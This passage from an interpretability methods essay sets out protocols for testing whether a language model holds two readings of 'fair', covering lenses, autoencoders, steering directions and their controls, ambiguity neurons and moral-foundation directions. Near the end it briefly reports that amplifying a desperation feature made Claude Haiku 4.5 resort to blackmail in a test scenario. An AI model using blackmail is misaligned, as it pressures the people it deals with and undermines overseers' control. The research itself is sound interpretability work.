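A stronger check keeps the text the same and changes the target, as in the test with invented people. The researcher fine-tunes two copies of the target on verdicts alone, using verdicts consistent with identical treatment for one and tailored treatment for the other, then gives both the same open prompt. An oracle that only recovers the text will describe both copies identically. If its descriptions match the readings the copies learned, it must be using information in the activations other than the text, though that might be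 only the direction of the coming verdict. Including both the extra-visits and the equal-visits cases controls for this. The oracle should come from the original model because of the blind spots that Bersia and Gaintseva found. Passing this check would show that the oracle can detect a reading, but not that the original model has two readings.

With an autoencoder, the researcher can also change one phrase of the description, for example from "equal treatment" to "treatment according to need", and measure whether the reconstruction gets worse. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score doesn't support the original phrase. If it does, repeating the comparison on many cases, with a change to an unrelated phrase as a control, would show whether the effect is more than noise.

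Agreement between methods helps support an interpretation, but the methods may share errors, and when they disagree it isn't always clear which to trust. Gurnee and colleagues gave an automated auditor either the Jacobian lens or an autoencoder and had it assess 18 claims about what Claude Opus 4.6 was representing in six transcripts. The lens did about as well as the autoencoder in four of the transcripts. In another, the model had answered an English message in Russian. The autoencoder's output suggested that the model represented the user as Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared, while the lens listed nothing specifically Russian at those tokens. The scoring marked the lens wrong only because the accepted answers came from the earlier autoencoder study.

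Gurnee and colleagues think the lens could be highly useful for safety monitoring, since it takes little enough compute to flag transcripts for review at scale, but they don't claim it would be sufficient by itself. An experiment on "fair" can tolerate more mistakes than a safety monitor because it can average over many prompts. However, averaging won't remove a mistake that recurs whenever the topic is fairness, so the experiment needs controls.

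### A protocol for "fair"

The first step is to decide which words will count, before looking at any output from the open prompts. Otherwise it is too easy to find a word for each reading somewhere in a long list. A starting set might be:

| Words | What they count towards |
|---|---|
| "same", "uniform", "impartial" | reading A, identical treatment |
| "need", "barrier", "compensate" | reading B, attention to relevant differences |
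| "just", "moral", "ethics" | fairness in general |
| "debate", "depends", "controversial" | a sign of disagreement, but neither reading |

For the basic lens, each word must be a single token in the model's vocabulary. The list leaves out "identical", "tailored" and "obstacles" because they appear in the opening sentences, and in Gurnee and colleagues' tests, merely mentioning a concept in the prompt put it at the top of the lens's ranking on most trials. "Same" also needs care because it may describe the number of visits in the equal-visits case. The precedent prompts about the dyslexic pupil can filter the list. A word stays only if, in both the extra-visits and the equal-visits cases, it ranks higher after the precedent for its own reading than after the other precedent.

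Next, each reading gets its own score. Gurnee and colleagues used a suitable formula to detect whether a model was representing its situation as a test, with "fictional" and "simulation" as the chosen words:

score for A = average log-probability of A's words − average log-probability of 100 unrelated words

The subtraction cancels the softmax constraint that all probabilities add up to 1, so A and B can both score high. In its original use, this simple score agreed fairly well with an autoencoder's classifications (AUROC 0.85).

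The open prompt then needs three comparisons:

1. Forced prompts show whether the method can detect each reading. If the score for B doesn't rise after the precedent for B, a low score on the open prompt means nothing.
2. The unrelated version about whether the visits are "cheap" sets the threshold for each score.
3. A translation version keeps the case but ends with "Translate into French: Is that fair?" If the words for both readings rank just as high here, they probably belong to the general family of fairness words, like "whale" after "shark".

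The researcher should record both readings' scores at every token from the final question to the start of the answer, across the useful layers, and count how often both scores exceed their thresholds at the same token. The researcher should separately count the prompts where both readings appear but at different tokens, as the topic and the arithmetic problem did.

The prompt to the target should ask only for a verdict, because asking which meaning of "fair" applies would change the activations. Gurnee and colleagues showed this by putting two different questions before the same passage. The word "adjective" appeared in the lens at three tokens of the passage when the model was asked what part of speech would come next, but it did not appear when the model only had to predict the next word, which was going to be an adjective.

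A question to the oracle can't change the target's activations, but it can suggest an answer. "Is the model weighing equal treatment against disadvantage?" invites a yes. A neutral question would be "What standard is this text applying?" After collecting free answers, the researcher can measure the probability of a fixed set of replies, such as "identical treatment", "tailored treatment", and decoys such as "the cheapest treatment" and "the fastest treatment":

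change for A = log *P*(A's reply | open prompt) − average log *P*(A's reply | unrelated prompts)

The changes for A and B can both be positive, unlike changes in shares of a fixed list, because other replies can lose probability. The decoys' probabilities should not rise.

A grader who doesn't know which prompt each free description came from should mark whether the oracle's or autoencoder's description mentions A, B, both, neither or some other standard. The researcher should sample several descriptions of each activation and compare the counts with those from the text-only control. The researcher should claim that both readings are active only if the descriptions mention both more often than the control's do and the lens also gives a higher joint count. Neither result would show that both readings affect the verdict; showing that requires an intervention such as steering.

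These methods could add most in the "other" category. If many descriptions of the open prompt mention, say, giving priority to whoever is worst off, and the text-only control rarely does, the model may be using a reading that the experiment left out. The researcher can then write a forced prompt and a word list for that reading, and test it on cases that weren't used to find it.

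## Steering a model towards the reading it did not give

Suppose a model answers the open prompt about school visits as though "fair" meant identical treatment, so it calls the extra visits unfair. A researcher can add a direction for tailored treatment to the model's activations and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the tailored-treatment reading may already have been active but too weak to decide the answer, or the researcher may have introduced it. Clamping parse features in Pythia left the same two explanations open, because the researchers had activated those features themselves.

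### Estimating the direction

The usual method is to subtract one average from another:

**d** = average activation on prompts that force reading B − average activation on prompts that force reading A

Dividing **d** by its length gives a direction **v** of length 1. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that if the two sets of prompts also differ in length, syntax or answer format, the direction may encode those differences instead of the intended concept. The matched triples avoid most of these differences, but the direction can still encode the verdict. Suppose that only two entries of the activation at the question mark vary between prompts. The first is higher under reading B, and the second is higher when the model is about to answer "yes".

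| | Extra visits | Equal visits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading A forced | (1, 0) | (1, 4) | (1, 2) |
| Reading B forced | (4, 4) | (4, 0) | (4, 2) |

The averages differ by (3, 0), so **v** is (1, 0) and captures only the difference in reading. Using the extra-visits case alone would give a difference of (4, 4) − (1, 0) = (3, 4), which has length 5. The direction would then be (0.6, 0.8), which would push the model harder towards "yes" than towards reading B.

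The direction might also represent the word "tailored". To rule this out, the researcher can estimate a second direction from the precedents about the dyslexic pupil and check that it has the same effect.

The researcher then adds the direction to the activation **h** on the open prompt:

**h**′ = **h** + α × *r* × **v**

Here *r* is the average length of an activation at that layer, and α is the strength of the push as a share of that length. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) uses this form because activations are much longer in some layers and models than in others. If the average length is 10 and α is 10%, the push has length 1, and an open activation of (2, 2) becomes (3, 2).

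### Choosing the layer and the strength

Steering works much better at some layers than at others. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found that steering tends to work better when the two sets of activations used to build the direction are clearly separated. A researcher can measure this separation on the forced prompts and choose a layer before looking at answers to the open prompt. Trying every layer on the open prompt and reporting the best one would make even a useless direction look effective.

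Strong steering can damage the model. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, kept α between −20% and 20% and gave 11 steered models a general-knowledge test. Within that range, no model lost more than 2.25 percentage points, but at 40% one lost 5.2. The test can't show whether steering harmed Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, because that model scored 26% before steering and guessing gives 25%. For "fair", it also makes sense to check that the steered model still condemns the firm that visits only its directors' old schools, since that is unfair on both readings.

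Counting changed verdicts is a crude measure, because a model that is almost undecided can switch after any small disturbance. The log odds of "yes" over "no" are better, and the two school-visits cases make it possible to split the effect into two parts:

reading effect = (change on extra visits − change on equal visits) ÷ 2

approval effect = (change on extra visits + change on equal visits) ÷ 2

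If steering towards reading B changes the log odds of "yes" by +1.5 for extra visits and −0.9 for equal visits, the reading effect is 1.2 and the approval effect is 0.3. If the changes are +1.5 and +0.9, the reading effect is 0.3 and the approval effect is 1.2, so the direction mostly makes the model say "yes". The experiment that steered Qwen between rules and consequences could not rule out a general push of this kind.

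### Comparing with other directions

The basic control is to add random directions of the same length at the same layer and tokens. If the real direction were no different from a random one, it would have a larger reading effect than all of 99 random directions about 1% of the time.

A fine-tuning experiment by Nikas and colleagues shows why this control is needed. They trained Llama-3.3-70B while penalising changes to its activations outside a small set of directions associated with ambiguity. The error in the model's confidence on ambiguous questions fell from 0.543 to 0.090. When they used random directions instead, it fell to 0.136, so most of the improvement did not depend on choosing directions associated with ambiguity.

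Random directions are a fairly weak control, however, because the model's activations hardly vary along most of them. A stricter control is to shuffle the A and B labels among the forced prompts, recompute the direction and scale it to the same length.

Another useful control is a direction built from a definition that nobody would accept, such as "People facing unequal obstacles get costly treatment." This definition fits the extra visits but not the equal ones, just as reading B does. If the direction steers the open prompt as easily as the one for tailored treatment, then successful steering gives little evidence about which readings the model already had.

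### Recovering a reading or installing one

Steering can make a model label an unambiguous question as ambiguous. In one example from Nikas and colleagues, a model was asked when the current Dalai Lama was born. Without steering, its output labeled the question as unambiguous. After they added an ambiguity direction, the output stated that the phrasing could be slightly ambiguous because different people have held the title. The word "current" rules out previous Dalai Lamas, so steering did not recover a legitimate reading of the question.

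*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) also gives a theoretical reason for caution. It proves that steering almost surely puts a model into an internal state that no prompt can produce, so a steered model's answer may come from a state the unsteered model would never be in. This doesn't make steering useless, because the proof doesn't establish how far the steered state is from one that a prompt can produce.

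Several tests can make recovery more plausible than installation. The first is whether reading B was detectable before steering. Its own detector should score above baseline on the unsteered open prompt. Among cases with similar starting log odds, those with higher detector scores should also need weaker steering.

The size of the push matters too. In the invented example, the open prompt has a value of 2 along the direction, and the prompts that force reading B average 4. A push of 1 stays within the range of ordinary prompts, while a push of 10 goes far beyond it. A large push is a good reason to suspect installation, but a small one is only weak evidence of recovery, because even a small change, such as replacing "proper" with "tailored" in the opening sentence, can supply a reading that the model was not using.

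Removing reading B is more informative than adding it, because removal doesn't introduce the reading. If reading B was already influencing the answer, removing it while the model answers the open prompt, without other steering, should make the model even less likely to approve of the extra visits and more likely to approve of the equal ones. The prompt must not contain a label for either reading, unlike the prompt used when researchers ablated fairness neurons.

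The direction **v** is a poor choice for this test because, like any A-minus-B score, it doesn't measure B separately. A better test would use features that measure B separately and set each one to its average value on the "cheap" version of the prompt.

Setting part of an activation to zero is riskier than replacing it with its average. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) studied activation entries that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. Zeroing these entries at one layer of Mistral-7B raised its perplexity to 26 million from a baseline of 5, while replacing them with their averages left it at 5. The model depended on the entries being large, but they carried almost no information about the particular text. So a drop in performance after zeroing is not enough to show that the removed part represented anything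 relevant.

An even better test of recovery is to remove reading A and leave B alone. If the model then gives answers based on tailored treatment, the researcher has not supplied them. The model might just fall back on "yes" when it loses its usual standard, so the researcher should also check that approval of the equal visits falls as approval of the extra visits rises. Later layers might still compute reading B only because A is missing. Checking for B with its detector at or before the layer of the intervention helps answer this objection, since the intervention can't affect anything earlier.

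Finally, the effect should be absent where the reading doesn't apply. Nikas and colleagues built their directions from ambiguous AmbiEnt sentences and clear rewrites, and measured how much steering changed the log odds of a model calling a sentence ambiguous:

selectivity = average effect on ambiguous sentences − average effect on clear rewrites

In the lower-middle layers, the effect was larger on ambiguous sentences, though the researchers describe it as weak. They chose the layer where selectivity was highest, which probably makes the effect look somewhat stronger than it is. They also caution that they may not have found representations of ambiguity itself, and they did not separate ambiguity from difficulty or uncertainty.

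For "fair", the same push should have little effect when the model is asked whether the visits are cheap or to translate "Is that fair?" into French. If the model starts discussing rural pupils' obstacles in its translation, the push is forcing a topic into the output. Little effect on these prompts doesn't prove that the push recovered a reading the model already had, because a newly installed reading might also affect only questions about fairness. The result is convincing mainly when combined with the evidence from detection and removal.

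### Ambiguity neurons

In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) found that a few neurons, sometimes just one, can indicate whether a question is ambiguous. They studied instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B. They use "neuron" to mean one entry of the residual stream, not a unit inside a feed-forward network.

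The questions came from two datasets. AmbigQA contains questions with several plausible interpretations, such as who won the most valuable player award at the 2018 All-Star game, without specifying the sport. SituatedQA contains questions that leave out a time or place, such as who was president in 1989. Each ambiguous question had a clear version with the missing detail added.

For each question, they averaged the layer 14 activations over all tokens. They trained a probe on 400 questions of each kind and tested it on 1,000 of each. They then ranked the neurons by the size of their weights in the probe, and had to disturb only one neuron in Mistral, one in Gemma and three in Llama to ruin its accuracy. The same neurons ranked highest for both datasets.

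They then steered the models on 500 ambiguous questions that each model had originally answered directly. The direction came from comparing ambiguous questions on which the model had declined to give a direct answer with clear questions. GPT-4.1 judged whether the steered model now asked for clarification, pointed out that the question was unclear, or declined to answer. These are the AmbigQA results:

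| | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons selected | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Probe accuracy, whole activation | 93% | 91% | 95% |
| Probe accuracy, selected neurons only | 90% | 89% | 92% |
| Abstained after steering the selected neurons | 18% | 52% | 13% |
| Abstained after steering the whole activation | 69% | 63% | 54% |

The results on SituatedQA were similar. Steering the selected neurons the other way also made the models answer between 17% and 56% of the questions on which they had abstained. Prompting-based methods for identifying ambiguous AmbigQA questions were right only 48% to 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. The activations therefore contained a signal that the models' replies did not reveal.

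This is evidence about the fourth claim, that a model registers ambiguity, but not about which readings the model represents. A neuron whose activation is high for both the award question and the president question can't specify basketball or Russia. To show that a neuron represents a particular reading, an experiment would have to show that steering it changes the answer from one country's president to another's.

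Some of the abstentions don't show that the model recognized an ambiguity either. When asked about Iraq's current prime minister after steering, Gemma responded that it had no access to real-time information. That counts as abstaining, but it doesn't mention a second interpretation. The neuron may partly control a general tendency to decline to answer.

The signal may also depend partly on the length of the question rather than its ambiguity. The clear questions are longer because they contain an added detail. Mistral's single neuron is entry 2070, and *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Mistral-7B's abnormally large values occur at this entry. These values usually appear at the first token and a few others, such as punctuation marks, and hardly vary with the text. Their average over all tokens could therefore depend on the question's length. If the entry is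 300 at the first token and about 0 elsewhere, its average is 30 for a question of ten tokens and 20 for one of fifteen. A threshold of 25 would then separate short questions from long ones.

Questions also vary in length for other reasons, so length may not explain all of the 90% accuracy, but punctuation could contribute too. The layers also fit this explanation, since the large values in Mistral-7B form at layer 2 and the probes reached nearly their full accuracy before layer 5.

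Zhang, Duan and colleagues showed that their classifiers correctly labelled 89% to 98% of 1,000 mostly clear questions from a third dataset, but if those questions are also long, the classifiers could still be detecting length. A better test would match the two sets for length and use the last token instead of an average. They also report no comparison with equally large changes to other single neurons. Mistral depends heavily on entry 2070, so changing it might alter the answers for reasons unrelated to ambiguity.

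*AmbiSteer* (2026) takes a related approach, steering models that answer questions about images to give several readings. It builds directions from pairs of replies in which one asks for clarification or lists interpretations and the other commits to a single interpretation. Such a direction captures a style of response, and may also capture differences in length and wording between the replies. As with models trained to list several answers, if a steered model lists a second reading, that wouldn't show that the reading was active beforehand.

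### Directions for moral foundations

*Tracing Moral Foundations* is closer to the question of "fair" because it studies fairness as one of five moral foundations, alongside care, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Yu and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used over 200 one-sentence scenarios for each foundation, such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a school play (care). GPT-5-mini wrote most of the scenarios, and people checked them. To find each foundation's direction, Yu and colleagues took the average last-token activation for its scenarios and subtracted the average for breaches of ordinary social norms.

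The directions distinguished all five foundations from the social-norm baseline on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. This held in all seven base models, so the directions do not depend on instruction tuning. The separation was modest, with the median AUROC at the best layers ranging from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority. Loyalty and authority were also hard to tell apart in all 14 models.

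Instruction tuning changed the directions differently in each model, making care easier to distinguish in Llama-3.1-8B and sanctity easier to distinguish in Mistral-7B, but all five foundations harder to distinguish in Qwen2.5-7B. A researcher looking for readings of "fair" should also test the base version, because instruction tuning may have weakened a reading that the base model represents clearly.

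Yu and colleagues measured the effect of steering with a questionnaire that asks for ratings from 1 to 5. They computed each score from the probabilities of the five ratings and plotted it against steering strength. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, steering towards a foundation raised its score in a nearly straight line. In Llama-3.1-8B, the slope was 0.41 for the base version and 1.42 for the tuned one. At a slope of 1.42, the strongest steering they used, 20%, raised the score by about 0.28 points. Tuning also made Mistral easier to steer, but made the Qwen models harder to steer.

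The 68 successes are less impressive than they seem, because each required only one suitable layer. For each combination, the researchers tried every layer (Llama-3.1-8B has 32) and selected the one with the steepest upward slope among those with a good linear fit. Small pushes in almost any direction have roughly linear effects, so a random direction might often pass too. The steering results include no random directions, so we can't tell how often one would.

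A second experiment partly avoids this problem. The researchers chose a layer using the first questionnaire, then measured how steering from authority towards care affected scores on a different questionnaire about values. The scores moved in the direction predicted by moral psychology in 64 of 84 comparisons, six for each of 14 models. These comparisons overlap because some scores are averages of others, but all six predictions held in 8 models. A separate prediction about political ideology held in only 4.

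They also steered four model versions with sparse autoencoder features. For each foundation, they added up the directions of the ten features most closely aligned with the foundation's direction. Steering with this sum had a larger effect than steering with the original direction in 17 of 20 combinations, although it lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on the general-knowledge test by up to 3.45 points. Some features had plausible interpretations, such as physical suffering for care. But two of the features assigned to fairness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responded to the quality of scientific evidence and to descriptions of laws and policies, neither of which is a reading of "fair".

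Moral foundations such as care and loyalty are different concerns, not different readings of one word. Identical and tailored treatment are rival readings of what fairness requires, and people on both sides of the recruiting question appeal to fairness. A model could therefore have a good fairness direction that doesn't distinguish between the two readings.

The scoring also hides the relevant distinction. The questionnaire has separate items for equality and for proportionality, which means rewarding people according to what they contribute, but Yu and colleagues averaged the two into one fairness score. If steering raised agreement with equality by 0.4 points and lowered agreement with proportionality by 0.4, the fairness score wouldn't change. Reporting the two scores separately would be an easy improvement. Proportionality isn't the same as tailored treatment, but building one direction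 for equality and another for proportionality, then testing whether each raises its own score more than the other, would be much closer to a test of competing readings.

### Predicting which features will steer

A feature can pass every test for representing a reading and still have no effect on the model's verdict. In May 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team described two features, both active on the word "green", that seemed to mean the same thing. When the team asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the other had no effect.

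The two features influenced different later features. The researchers ranked these *downstream connections* by the weight between two features, adjusted for how often they are active together. The feature that changed the answer was connected to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green", while the other was connected to features for web colour codes. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, suppressing this second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

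To see whether such connections are useful for prediction, they collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features from most to least likely to be that one, and the researchers scored each ranking:

score = (rank of the correct feature − 1) ÷ (number of features − 1)

A perfect ranking scores 0 and guessing averages 0.5. With only the texts that most activated each feature, Claude scored 0.457. Adding the output words that each feature promotes barely helped (0.446), but adding the downstream connections instead reduced the score to 0.381. With all three, Claude scored 0.355, which in a group of four would put the correct feature in about second place on average. The connections help but are far from sufficient. Ten groups is a small sample, and the team presents the work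 as preliminary.

Another of their examples is closer to a value judgment. Several features seemed to represent desperation, but most were connected to features for discussing it. Only one had connections that suggested acting on it, and only that one made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a test scenario when the researchers increased its activity.

Features for "equal treatment" could differ in the same way. One might be connected to features for describing legal doctrines or political arguments, and another to features for approving or condemning a decision. If steering the first has no effect on the school-visits verdict, the researcher can test it while the model summarizes the arguments about equal treatment. An effect there would show that the feature does influence the model's output, but on a different task.
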